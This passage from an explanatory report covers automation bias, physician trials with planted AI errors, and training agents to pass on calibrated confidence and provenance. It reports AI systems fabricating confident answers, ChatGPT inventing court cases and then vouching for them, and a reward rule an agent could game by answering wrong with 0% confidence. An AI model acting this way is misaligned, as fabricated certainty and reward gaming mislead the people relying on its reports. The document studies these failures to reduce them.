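A separate monitor also helped with ordinary tool failures. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into the tools of agents working with files, databases and a web server. The monitor checked the agents' work against the tools' structured output and told them what to correct. Confidently stated false answers fell from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%, and correct recoveries rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

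A check can create false assurance if the receiver does not know what it covers. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents were given spatially impossible evidence. None of the eleven models challenged the impossibility, and some called a verification tool that examined only the timestamps, accepted its positive result and reported full confidence.

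## Physicians and other people relying on model advice

Automation bias affects physicians as it does other people who rely on automated aids, even though a physician can check a model's advice against years of practice, look it up or ask a colleague.

### Earlier research on automated aids

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of the errors of commission and omission that automation bias causes. They concluded that both novices and experts make these errors, as do individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent them. The errors occur partly because people monitor an aid less closely when other tasks compete for their attention.

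Two years later, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies with a focus on healthcare. Decision aids usually improved clinicians' overall performance, but wrong advice led some to abandon correct decisions. Goddard's team was more hopeful about remedies, listing training, personal accountability and up-to-date confidence levels beside the advice among the measures that might help.

According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people check a highly accurate aid less, so they are less likely to notice when it fails. Suppose an aid makes 100 errors in 1,000 prescriptions and a doctor catches half of them, which leaves 50. If a better aid makes only 20 errors but the doctor catches just two, 18 remain. Patients are safer with the better aid, even though the doctor catches a much smaller share of its errors.

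Wrong advice misleads experienced physicians too, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

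*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used crowd workers who had no stake in the tasks, while the other four studies all tested experts on work that resembled their own. Some of the bias in the literature may therefore come from participants who don't care about the result, though that can't explain the radiologists' errors.

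People can also trust a machine too little. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that ignoring accurate recommendations also has drawbacks. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) may have observed this in a randomised trial with 50 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Distrust may not explain the whole gap, because physicians may also have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

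### Physicians given advice with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Every case came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, which the physicians could open or ignore, and they could also use conventional reference sources.

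The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. The other half received all six unaltered. Three reviewers, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
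|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores on the affected cases by about 23 points, twice the raw gap of 11.6 points across all six. The effect was probably larger for physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

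As with the false assurances in the code audits, the 23-point difference combines the loss of correct advice with the effect of wrong advice. Separating the two would require a third group with no AI advice, but the trial's registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), lists only two groups. The trial therefore shows that the quality of the advice strongly influenced trained physicians, but not that wrong advice was worse than none.

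It also doesn't show how much the wording mattered, because the researchers did not vary how confident the recommendations sounded. NEJM Clinician asks how vulnerable physicians are to a "fluency trap". *Augmentation or erosion* says fluent, assured language plausibly strengthens automation bias, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Half of the recommendations in the affected group were wrong, which is probably far more than a physician would see in practice. Frequent errors give physicians more chances to become suspicious, so the trial may understate how often they would accept a rare error.

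Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring, but it is indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the clinical notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot with those of physicians who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. But such a comparison detects only systematic differences, and a physician who accepted one wrong assessment in fifty would hardly change the overall pattern.

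### A traffic light beside the advice

In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning signal would help. As they report in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases, and this time everyone received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors in three of them. One group saw the advice alone. The other also saw two cues:

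- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests
- an accuracy rating for the recommendation on that case, averaged from three models of different families and shown as a number and a traffic light

Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, has a copy of the trial's registry entry, which gives the rules for the light. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if the average was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy was 80% and the three models gave ratings of 95%, 90% and 40%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

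Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Comparing it with the 14-point loss in the first trial would be misleading because the scoring rules changed. The top diagnosis was worth up to two points per case in the first trial's registration and up to 18 in the second's.

This is some of the best evidence that people can use displayed uncertainty. The uncertainty came from three other models that assessed ChatGPT's recommendation, not from ChatGPT's own stated confidence, so it was closer to the separate check that helped one of the code auditors. A percentage from ChatGPT itself might have helped less, because models often state nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

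Because the cues appeared together, the trial can't show which of them helped. The figure for general accuracy seems less likely to have helped. It was the same for every case, so physicians could not use it to identify the three flawed ones, and half of the recommendations were wrong regardless of ChatGPT's score on the medical tests. It may still have reminded physicians that the model makes mistakes. The trial also can't separate the effect of the number from that of the colour, or the effect of the information in the ratings from the general caution that a red light might produce. Adding a group that saw randomly coloured lights would help separate the last two.

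The 7.6 points are also an average over sound and flawed advice. Physicians may have rejected more wrong recommendations but also a few right ones, and a developer would want to know both numbers. The researchers also planted the errors, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. When several models make the same mistake on their own, the light could be green even though the diagnosis is wrong.

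A system can also hide doubtful advice instead of marking it, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which people miss something that is present. This may be because people take the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

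### Citations that appear to support the answer

Better decisions on average can hide new mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After choosing an answer, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

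Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the question, since no group reconsidered without CORA.

The table covers decisions in which exactly one of the two, physician or CORA, was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
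|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A citation that seemed to support CORA's answer made physicians more willing to change their own, whether CORA was right or wrong. Giving such citations some weight was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physician raters thought at least one citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But a cited passage can discuss the right disease without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

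The same counts also show that physicians sometimes trusted CORA too little. When they thought a citation supported CORA, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements (84%). The physicians' own decisions were right in 101 (70%), so they would have done better by following CORA every time. When they saw no support, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 disagreements, but the physicians ended with only 40 right answers. They rejected good advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

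That calculation doesn't justify following CORA blindly. The researchers used only questions for which its search had found enough material, and a physician who always defers can't catch any of its errors. The figure of 8 in 23 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 17% to 53%. The experiment didn't assign supportive citations at random, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have rated its citations more generously.

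### When disagreeing takes more work

The design of a form can influence how readily people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct fewer errors when doing so takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used a task much like checking the contract dates. Participants recruited online looked at ten tables from company reports and judged statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves, so they could control which were wrong.

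Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. As expected, those with the extra work made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. But they also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, slightly above the other group's 66%, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work made people less willing to disagree but no less accurate overall. It would still be a problem for a company that worries more about missed errors than false alarms.

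Participants who had expressed more favourable attitudes to AI a week earlier missed more errors and were less accurate. A bonus for the top 10% made no clear difference. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start, rather than three correct ones, also made no clear difference to how well participants found later errors.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required applying the definitions on the screen, they caught 31%. A reviewer may therefore approve a figure because it appears in the source, even if it is the wrong one for the task.

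### How wording affects trust

Experiments with the general public have tested the effect of wording more directly than the physician trials did. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had about 400 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

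This result makes the loss of hedges in a pipeline more serious, because a model summarising another model's output would normally remove the kind of hedge that worked best, a first-person statement such as "I'm not sure". Even a summary that preserves the doubt may restate it impersonally.

In a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, participants read a model's answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra text did not make the answer more likely to be right.

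When the researchers used the matched phrasing, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers can use doubt expressed in words, whereas the agents described earlier largely ignored reliability scores. But the wording only helps if it reflects a useful signal, and a model's own hedges often fail to do that.

### Invented cases in a court filing

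In 2023, two New York lawyers representing a passenger in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Ibrahim and colleagues use the case as an example of skilled professionals relying on plausible but inaccurate output.

One lawyer got the false citations from ChatGPT, and another signed the brief without checking the decisions. The airline's lawyers then reported that they could not find the cases. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was that it was real and that the others were in standard legal databases. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

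Each invented decision had a case name, a court and a reference number, so it looked as if a lawyer had found it through research. Asking the model again produced more assurances but no new evidence. The opponents discovered the problem by searching for the decisions themselves, which they had a strong reason to do. Most readers of a business report or a medical summary have no strong reason to check it this way.

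Similar cases have occurred, although their frequency is hard to estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. They found that reports involving overreliance on AI of any kind had increased as more people used AI. The database contains only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show how many others readers accepted.

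### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on that output, which the Act calls "automation bias."

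These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A doctor who consults a general-purpose chatbot may not be using a high-risk system.

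Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had learned how to evaluate a model's output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of its introduction, so using AI may weaken the skills people need to oversee it. In recruitment, *Check the box!* found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the AI's output, and that both software design and organisational rules need attention.

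## Training agents to pass on a calibrated probability

Physicians made better decisions when they saw accuracy ratings beside a model's advice, but agents largely ignored the reliability scores attached to false search results. Agents may therefore need training to use a probability as well as to produce one. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained both the sending and the receiving agent with a method called MASCAL.

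In the main test, a planner takes a question that requires several facts and picks out its first part. An upstream agent searches Wikipedia once, answers that part and writes a report. A downstream agent reads the report, can search twice more, and answers the whole question. All the agents are copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters.

Each report contains the task, the answer, a rationale with quoted evidence, and a probability *c* that the answer is correct. Suppose the question is where a company's founder was born, and the report names the founder as Maria Keller. If *c* is 95%, the downstream agent can look up Keller's birthplace right away, but if *c* is 30%, it can use one of its searches to check the name first.

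### Reading the probability from two tokens

After answering, the agent writes a short analysis of what could be wrong. It then has to write one of two reserved tokens, one meaning "high" and the other "low". MASCAL takes the model's internal scores for these two tokens, *z*ₕ for "high" and *z*ₗ for "low", and converts the difference into a probability:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.5 for "high" gives 82%. The probability doesn't depend on which token the agent then writes, so two answers marked "high" can have probabilities of 55% and 95%.

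### Why honesty earns the highest reward

Let *Y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent's reward for its confidence is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², provided that its output has the required format. This is one minus the answer's Brier score, so honesty pays best here too. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

$$1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* equals *p*. If the true chance is 70%, an agent that reports 70% scores 0.79 on average, while one that reports 95% scores about 0.73 and one that reports 100% scores 0.70.

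Squaring the error matters. With a reward of 1 − |*Y* − *c*|, an agent that is right 70% of the time would earn an average of 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for claiming certainty, so training would push it to exaggerate its confidence.

Under this formula, an honest agent's reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is close to 0 or 1, so an agent could earn the full reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0%. Fan and colleagues apply this reward only to the written analysis and train the reasoning and the answer with a separate reward for being correct, which removes most of the incentive to cheat.

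The reward changes the probability indirectly, by making the more useful analyses more likely. MASCAL therefore adds a loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, on the probability itself:

$$L=-\bigl[Y\log c+(1-Y)\log(1-c)\bigr].$$

This logarithmic score also favours honesty, as Lin and colleagues note. Its slope with respect to the score difference is *c* − *Y*. If an agent reports 80%, each wrong answer pushes the difference down with a strength of 0.8 and each right answer pushes it up with a strength of 0.2, so the pushes balance when four out of five answers are right.

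### Teaching the receiver to use the probability

The researchers trained the upstream agent first, then froze it and had it write reports on questions outside its training set. They trained the downstream agent on these reports, so it saw realistic mistakes and the probabilities the upstream agent attached to them. The downstream agent also learned to give a probability for its own final answer.

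To strengthen the effect of the upstream probability, the researchers measured which parts of the receiver's output depended on it. They took an output the receiver had already written, replaced the probability in the report with a note that it was unavailable, and had the same model recompute how likely each token was. Suppose the receiver had started a search to check Keller's name. If the token that started the search was 60% likely with the upstream probability visible and 20% likely without it, including that probability had tripled the chance of checking.

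Each token then gets a weight *w*, based on the change Δ in the logarithm of its probability:

$$s=\tanh|\Delta|,\qquad w=1+0.5\,(s-\bar s),$$

where *s̄* is the average of *s* over the whole output. Tripling a probability gives an *s* of 0.8. If the average is 0.1, that token gets a weight of 1.35, while a token that didn't depend on the number gets 0.95.

The weight multiplies the ordinary training signal, which makes a token more likely if the final answer scored better than the receiver's other attempts at the question and less likely if it scored worse. Training therefore reinforces reliance on the probability when it accompanies good answers and discourages it otherwise. The extra scoring lengthened training by 3% to 14% but isn't needed once the system is in use.

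### Results with and without the signal

Fan and colleagues tested two other designs. In one, two upstream agents separately answer the first part of the question and the receiver combines their reports. In the other, the receiver reviews a complete solution to a logic or mathematics problem. The table shows accuracy.

| System | One report | Two reports | Logic review | Mathematics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
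| Trained single agent | 50.47% | 50.47% | 71.54% | 72.77% |
| Trained team, no probability | 47.49% | 54.78% | 73.85% | 72.91% |
| MASCAL | 59.00% | 61.45% | 76.59% | 78.69% |
| MASCAL, probability hidden | 50.00% | 54.98% | 76.28% | 77.42% |
| MASCAL, random probability | 49.32% | 54.80% | 73.86% | 73.07% |

The trained team did worse than a single agent when it used one report and no probability. This is common for teams of small models. *On the Uncertainty of Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team across five open models and six tests. A single agent was the most accurate in 13 of the 30 combinations of model and test.

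MASCAL's gains varied widely between question sets. With one report, it beat the team without a probability by 20 percentage points on 2WikiMultihopQA, but by only 6 on MuSiQue, the set it had trained on. On MuSiQue, it beat the single agent by 2 points.

The receivers used the probability as intended, searching more often or revising more of the answers under review when it was low. But the 9-point drop when the researchers hid it probably overstates the benefit of passing it on, because the receivers had learned to depend on it. It is fairer to compare separate teams, each trained with one more component than the last.

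| Training and handoff | One report | Two reports | Logic review | Mathematics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to answer correctly | 47.49% | 54.78% | 73.85% | 72.91% |
| Calibration training added | 53.28% | 56.23% | 73.89% | 76.01% |
| Probability also passed on | 55.45% | 57.26% | 73.92% | 78.32% |
| Weighting also added | 59.00% | 61.45% | 76.59% | 78.69% |

With one report, half of the 11.5-point gain appeared before the agents exchanged any probabilities. Passing them on added 2.2 points, and weighting added 3.6. Practice in analysing doubt may improve the answers themselves, which could explain that first half. In related work on single models, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the written analysis lowered accuracy in mathematics and programming.

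A single agent with calibration training scored 52.97%, almost the same as the calibrated team whose members did not share probabilities. The team had a clear lead only when its members shared them. The tables give no margins of error, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

The final probabilities were also useful for deciding which answers to withhold. When the system gave only the 20% of answers it was most confident about, 86% to 97% of them were right, depending on the design. The probabilities were less useful for fixing errors. With one report, rerunning the pipeline on the least confident 20% of answers raised overall accuracy by 0.74 points, while rerunning it on a random 20% lowered accuracy by 0.17.

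### Longer chains

The researchers also tested the same agents, without further training, on questions requiring three or four steps. On the four-step questions, MASCAL was right 20.19% of the time and the team without the signal 17.21%. Their Brier scores differed much more: MASCAL scored 0.1741 and the other team 0.6737. A team that was right 17.21% of the time but claimed 90% confidence in every answer would also have scored about 0.67.

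On four-step questions, MASCAL scored slightly worse than a constant forecast. Giving every answer a 20% chance of being right would have scored about 0.161, though choosing that figure would have required knowing the accuracy in advance. MASCAL's AUROC was 0.76, so it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities must have been noticeably miscalibrated, perhaps because it had trained only on easier, two-step questions. On three-step questions it scored 0.190, clearly better than the 0.235 of a constant forecast.

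### When a signal is worse than none

Fan and colleagues conclude that an uncalibrated probability can mislead the receiver more than a missing one. When they trained MASCAL without the loss on the probability, accuracy with two reports fell to 51.81%, below the 54.78% of the team that exchanged no probabilities.

That result doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because the incoming reports may still have carried calibrated probabilities. The paper describes removing the loss from the downstream agent's training. In the other three tests, the version without the loss was more accurate than the team without a signal.

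The test with random values is more direct evidence. In mathematics reviews, accuracy was 77.42% when the researchers hid the probability but 73.07% when they replaced it with a random number. In logic reviews, the figures were 76.28% and 73.86%. A random number may lead a reviewer to change a right answer or keep a wrong one, whereas a reviewer that sees no number can still judge the solution on its merits. In the search tests, random numbers hurt performance about as much as hiding the probability did.

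These receivers had learned to rely on the probability, so a false one may have hurt their performance more than that of a model without this training. A developer could cause the same problem by replacing the upstream model or by using software that fills in a default value when a probability is missing.

Writing the probability as text also worked worse than reading it from the two tokens. With one report, a version of MASCAL that wrote its probabilities as text was right 49.97% of the time, 9 points below the standard version. In the logic test, its upstream probabilities had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The text version did better in mathematics reviews, where it scored 77.42%, compared with 72.91% for the team without a signal.

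*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* offers three reasons for the difference:

- Writing a number involves chance. If a model wavers evenly between 60% and 80%, its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 70%.
- Models tend to reuse a few favourite numbers. On mathematics problems, trained models that wrote their confidence offered 15 to 22 usable cut-offs, compared with 372 for the two-token method.
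- Training can make a written number more or less likely after the model has produced it, but can't adjust its value directly.

Developers can recover some of the lost information without retraining. The researchers replaced the number a model wrote with the average of the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For a model trained only to answer mathematics problems correctly, this raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, but calibration remained much worse than with the two-token method.

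### Estimating inherited uncertainty without retraining the agents

Several other methods leave the agents as they are and estimate how uncertainty builds up over a chain. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainty *U* of each of *N* steps, based on token probabilities, with a weight *W*:

$$U_{\text{agent}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}.$$

Squaring gives a very uncertain step more influence. With equal weights, steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.41, compared with an ordinary average of 0.30. The weights increase when the agent seems to have strayed from the question or when a search result doesn't fit the action that produced it. A small statistical model learns the weights from hand-labelled examples.

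On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require implicit reasoning, this method raised GPT-4o's AUROC to 0.81, from 0.71 for the best method that looked at a single step. On HotpotQA, it scored 0.778, slightly below the 0.781 of a plain average over the steps, so the elaborate weights are not always worth the labelling. The method's output is also a relative score, which can rank runs by risk but can't be read as a probability of error.

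*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) separates the uncertainty of a decision into a part that arises at that step and a part inherited from earlier steps. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of the two Northgate contracts, and then copies the renewal date with complete certainty. The copying step alone has zero entropy. But if the contracts have different dates, repeated runs would return each date half the time, which is one bit of uncertainty, all inherited from the choice of contract.

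UProp estimates inherited uncertainty by running the whole task several times and sampling alternative decisions at every step. By default, it uses ten runs and ten samples per step, which is about 500 generated decisions for a five-step task. Averaged over five models, including the closed models GPT-4.1-Nano and GPT-3.5-Turbo, its AUROC was 0.77 on operating-system tasks, compared with 0.75 for the best alternative. On StrategyQA, its average was 0.63, compared with 0.59, but its AUROC for GPT-4.1-Nano was only 0.54, so the method gives little protection there.

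PropUQ-MAS, the formula described earlier for combining an agent's own risk with the risk it inherits, needs only one run. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three agents calculated how many hours each of four painters worked. Two wrongly divided the hours by four, and a summariser followed them while putting its own chance of error at 10%. The two wrong agents had reported risks of 20% and 30%, and the summariser's acceptance score for each was 90%. The third, which was right, had reported a risk of 5% and had an acceptance score of 30%. The formula gives

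$$1-0.90\,(1-0.90\times0.20)(1-0.90\times0.30)(1-0.30\times0.05)\approx47\%.$$

The warning was deserved, but 47% is hard to interpret as a probability. The formula counts each accepted report as another way to go wrong, even when the reports agree. With two fully accepted reports that are each 80% reliable, the answer would have at most a 64% chance of being right. That makes sense if the answer needs different facts from each report. If the reports are independent answers to the same question, as in the log-odds calculation for contract renewals, their agreement should raise the probability to 94%.

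The agents' self-reported acceptance scores help predict whether they will repeat an upstream error. When an upstream answer was wrong, agents repeated the error in 5% of cases with the lowest scores and 97% of cases with the highest. But setting every acceptance score to 100% usually lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02, so most of the benefit came from including the upstream risks at all.

### Closed models and mixed vendors

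The evidence for MASCAL comes from one family of small models. Besides the 8-billion-parameter model, Fan and colleagues trained versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which beat teams without the signal by 7 and 10 points. They left testing mixed model families for future work. Every task also had an answer that software could mark right or wrong. A company could label extracted contract dates as right or wrong by checking a sample, but a page of advice for the purchasing department has no single correct answer to train on.

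*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested handoffs between models from different companies, but the messages did not include probabilities. The receivers were GPT-4o-mini and models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. They had their own evidence and could answer 2,667 questions correctly without a message. When they also received a message, they got 297 of these (11%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% for one combination of receiver and test. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers examined, the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer.

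Labeling the message "unverified tool output" made no clear difference, nor did telling the receiver to prioritize its evidence. Deleting wrong messages helped, but deleting right ones lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points. For deletion to help overall, about 66% of the messages a detector flagged would have to be wrong on database questions, and 94% on one set of multi-step questions, though the latter figure rests on only 16 wrong messages. If a calibrated probability served as the detector, the deleted messages could therefore average at most a 34% chance of being right on the database questions and 6% on the multi-step ones. MASCAL's receiver can instead keep a doubtful report and search again, which is less drastic.

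Another problem with mixing vendors is that 80% from one model may not mean the same as 80% from another. Elahi and colleagues studied debating pairs, which included models from different families. They fitted a separate correction for each model on questions with known answers before combining the confidences. But a program, not another agent, used the corrected numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a receiving model would act on them sensibly.

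Developers can estimate a closed agent's confidence from outside. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) predicts an agent's chance of success from features of its whole run, and its method worked better than the alternatives on both closed and open models across eight benchmarks. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses another model's token probabilities to score each action the agent takes. The system can send low-scoring actions to a person, or return the score to the agent along with the tool's result.

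*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that one method that takes its confidence score from another model appeared well calibrated but separated successful runs from failed ones barely better than chance. The paper's own method breaks the claim that an agent completed its task into smaller claims, estimates the confidence of each from the record of the run, and combines the estimates. It produced more accurate confidence estimates on three benchmarks, and a reviewer can inspect the claims and evidence behind each one.

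## Recording where a claim came from and who checked it

Even a calibrated probability leaves out where a claim came from, how it was derived, and whether anyone checked it. Suppose the contract database gives two renewal dates a probability of 80% each. The extractor copied one from a faint stamp and inferred the other from the supplier's older contracts because a page was missing. If the supplier sends the missing page, only the inferred date needs rechecking, but the percentages don't show which date was inferred.

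The source also matters when a problem affects a whole batch. If the company learns that its scanner garbled every file from June, a program that stored only a percentage with each date can't find the dates that came from those files. And when two entries agree, their percentages don't show whether the extractor read two documents or the same document twice.

A provenance record supplies this missing information: where a claim came from, what happened to it afterwards and who checked it.

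### A record for one renewal date

This invented record belongs to one of the two Northgate contracts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Contract 4471 renews on 1 June 2027 |
| Source | Scan of contract 4471, page 12, clause 9.2 |
| How obtained | Retrieved: the extractor copied the date on 2 November 2026 |
| Checks | Script: the date falls after the signing date (passed). Person: none |
| Probability | 90% |
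| Calibration test | A clerk checked 200 stored dates with this score in October 2026, and 180 were right |
| Later changes | A script rewrote "01/06/2027" as "1 June 2027" on 3 November 2026 |

The "how obtained" field records whether a claim was retrieved from a source, computed from other claims by a fixed rule, or inferred from inconclusive evidence. Checking a retrieved claim means comparing it with the source, checking a computed claim means redoing the calculation, and checking an inferred claim means judging the reasoning.

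The last row could prevent an expensive mistake. If Northgate is an American company, "01/06/2027" probably means 6 January, but someone who sees only "1 June 2027" has no reason to question the date.

"None" and "unknown" also need to be separate values, because an empty field could mean either. "None" means nobody checked the date, while "unknown" means the information is missing.

Suppose the summariser uses this date and the contract's three-month notice period to write that Northgate must receive notice by 1 March 2027. This is a new claim, so it needs its own record. The table shows what each step should do with the fields.

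| Field | Extractor | Summariser | Program that sends the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Write the renewal date | Write the notice deadline | Copy the deadline |
| Source | Give the page and clause | Link to the records for the date and the notice period | Copy |
| How obtained | "Retrieved" | "Computed", with the rule | Copy |
| Checks | List each check and its result | Start a new list | Add any check made before sending |
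| Probability | Take it from the calibration test, or mark it unknown | Recompute it from both inputs | Copy it, or recompute it after a check |
| Calibration test | Name the test, or mark it unknown | Mark it unknown until someone has tested deadlines | Copy |
| Later changes | Start an empty list | Start an empty list | Add the decision and who approved it |

The summariser should not copy the 90% or the passed check into the new record. Both apply to the renewal date, and nobody has checked the deadline. Copying them would be a form of confidence laundering, even though every copied entry would be accurate.

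### Combining two claims

The deadline needs both inputs to be right. Suppose the renewal date has a 90% chance of being right and the notice period an 80% chance. Among 100 such contracts, about 10 have a wrong date and 20 have a wrong notice period. If all 10 wrong dates fall in contracts that also have a wrong notice period, 80 contracts have both inputs right. If the errors never overlap, 30 contracts have an error and 70 have none. For any two claims *A* and *B*,

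$$\max\bigl(0,\;P(A)+P(B)-1\bigr)\;\le\;P(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;\min\bigl(P(A),P(B)\bigr).$$

If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%.

The source field helps narrow this range. If the date and the notice period come from the same smudged page, the extractor will often get both right or both wrong, which moves the chance that both are right from 72% towards 80%. But when two reports give the same answer and share a source, their agreement should count for less, as in the earlier log-odds example. A program that has only the percentages can't make either adjustment.

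If a conclusion needs ten inputs, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is between 50% and 95%, or about 60% if the errors are independent. This range widens quickly as inputs are added. The calculation covers only the inputs, and the summariser may also apply the wrong rule, for example by counting 90 days instead of three months.

Keeping the links to both inputs, and not just the combined 72%, also shows which input is more useful to check. If a clerk confirms the notice period, the probability that the deadline is right rises to 90%, while confirming the renewal date would raise it only to 80%.

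Some sentences don't need all of their inputs to be right. If a summary lists 41 contracts that renew before April, and each date has an 80% chance of being right, about 33 will be right on average, whether or not the errors are independent. Telling the manager this average would be more useful than reporting the tiny chance that the whole list is correct.

### Standards for recording origin

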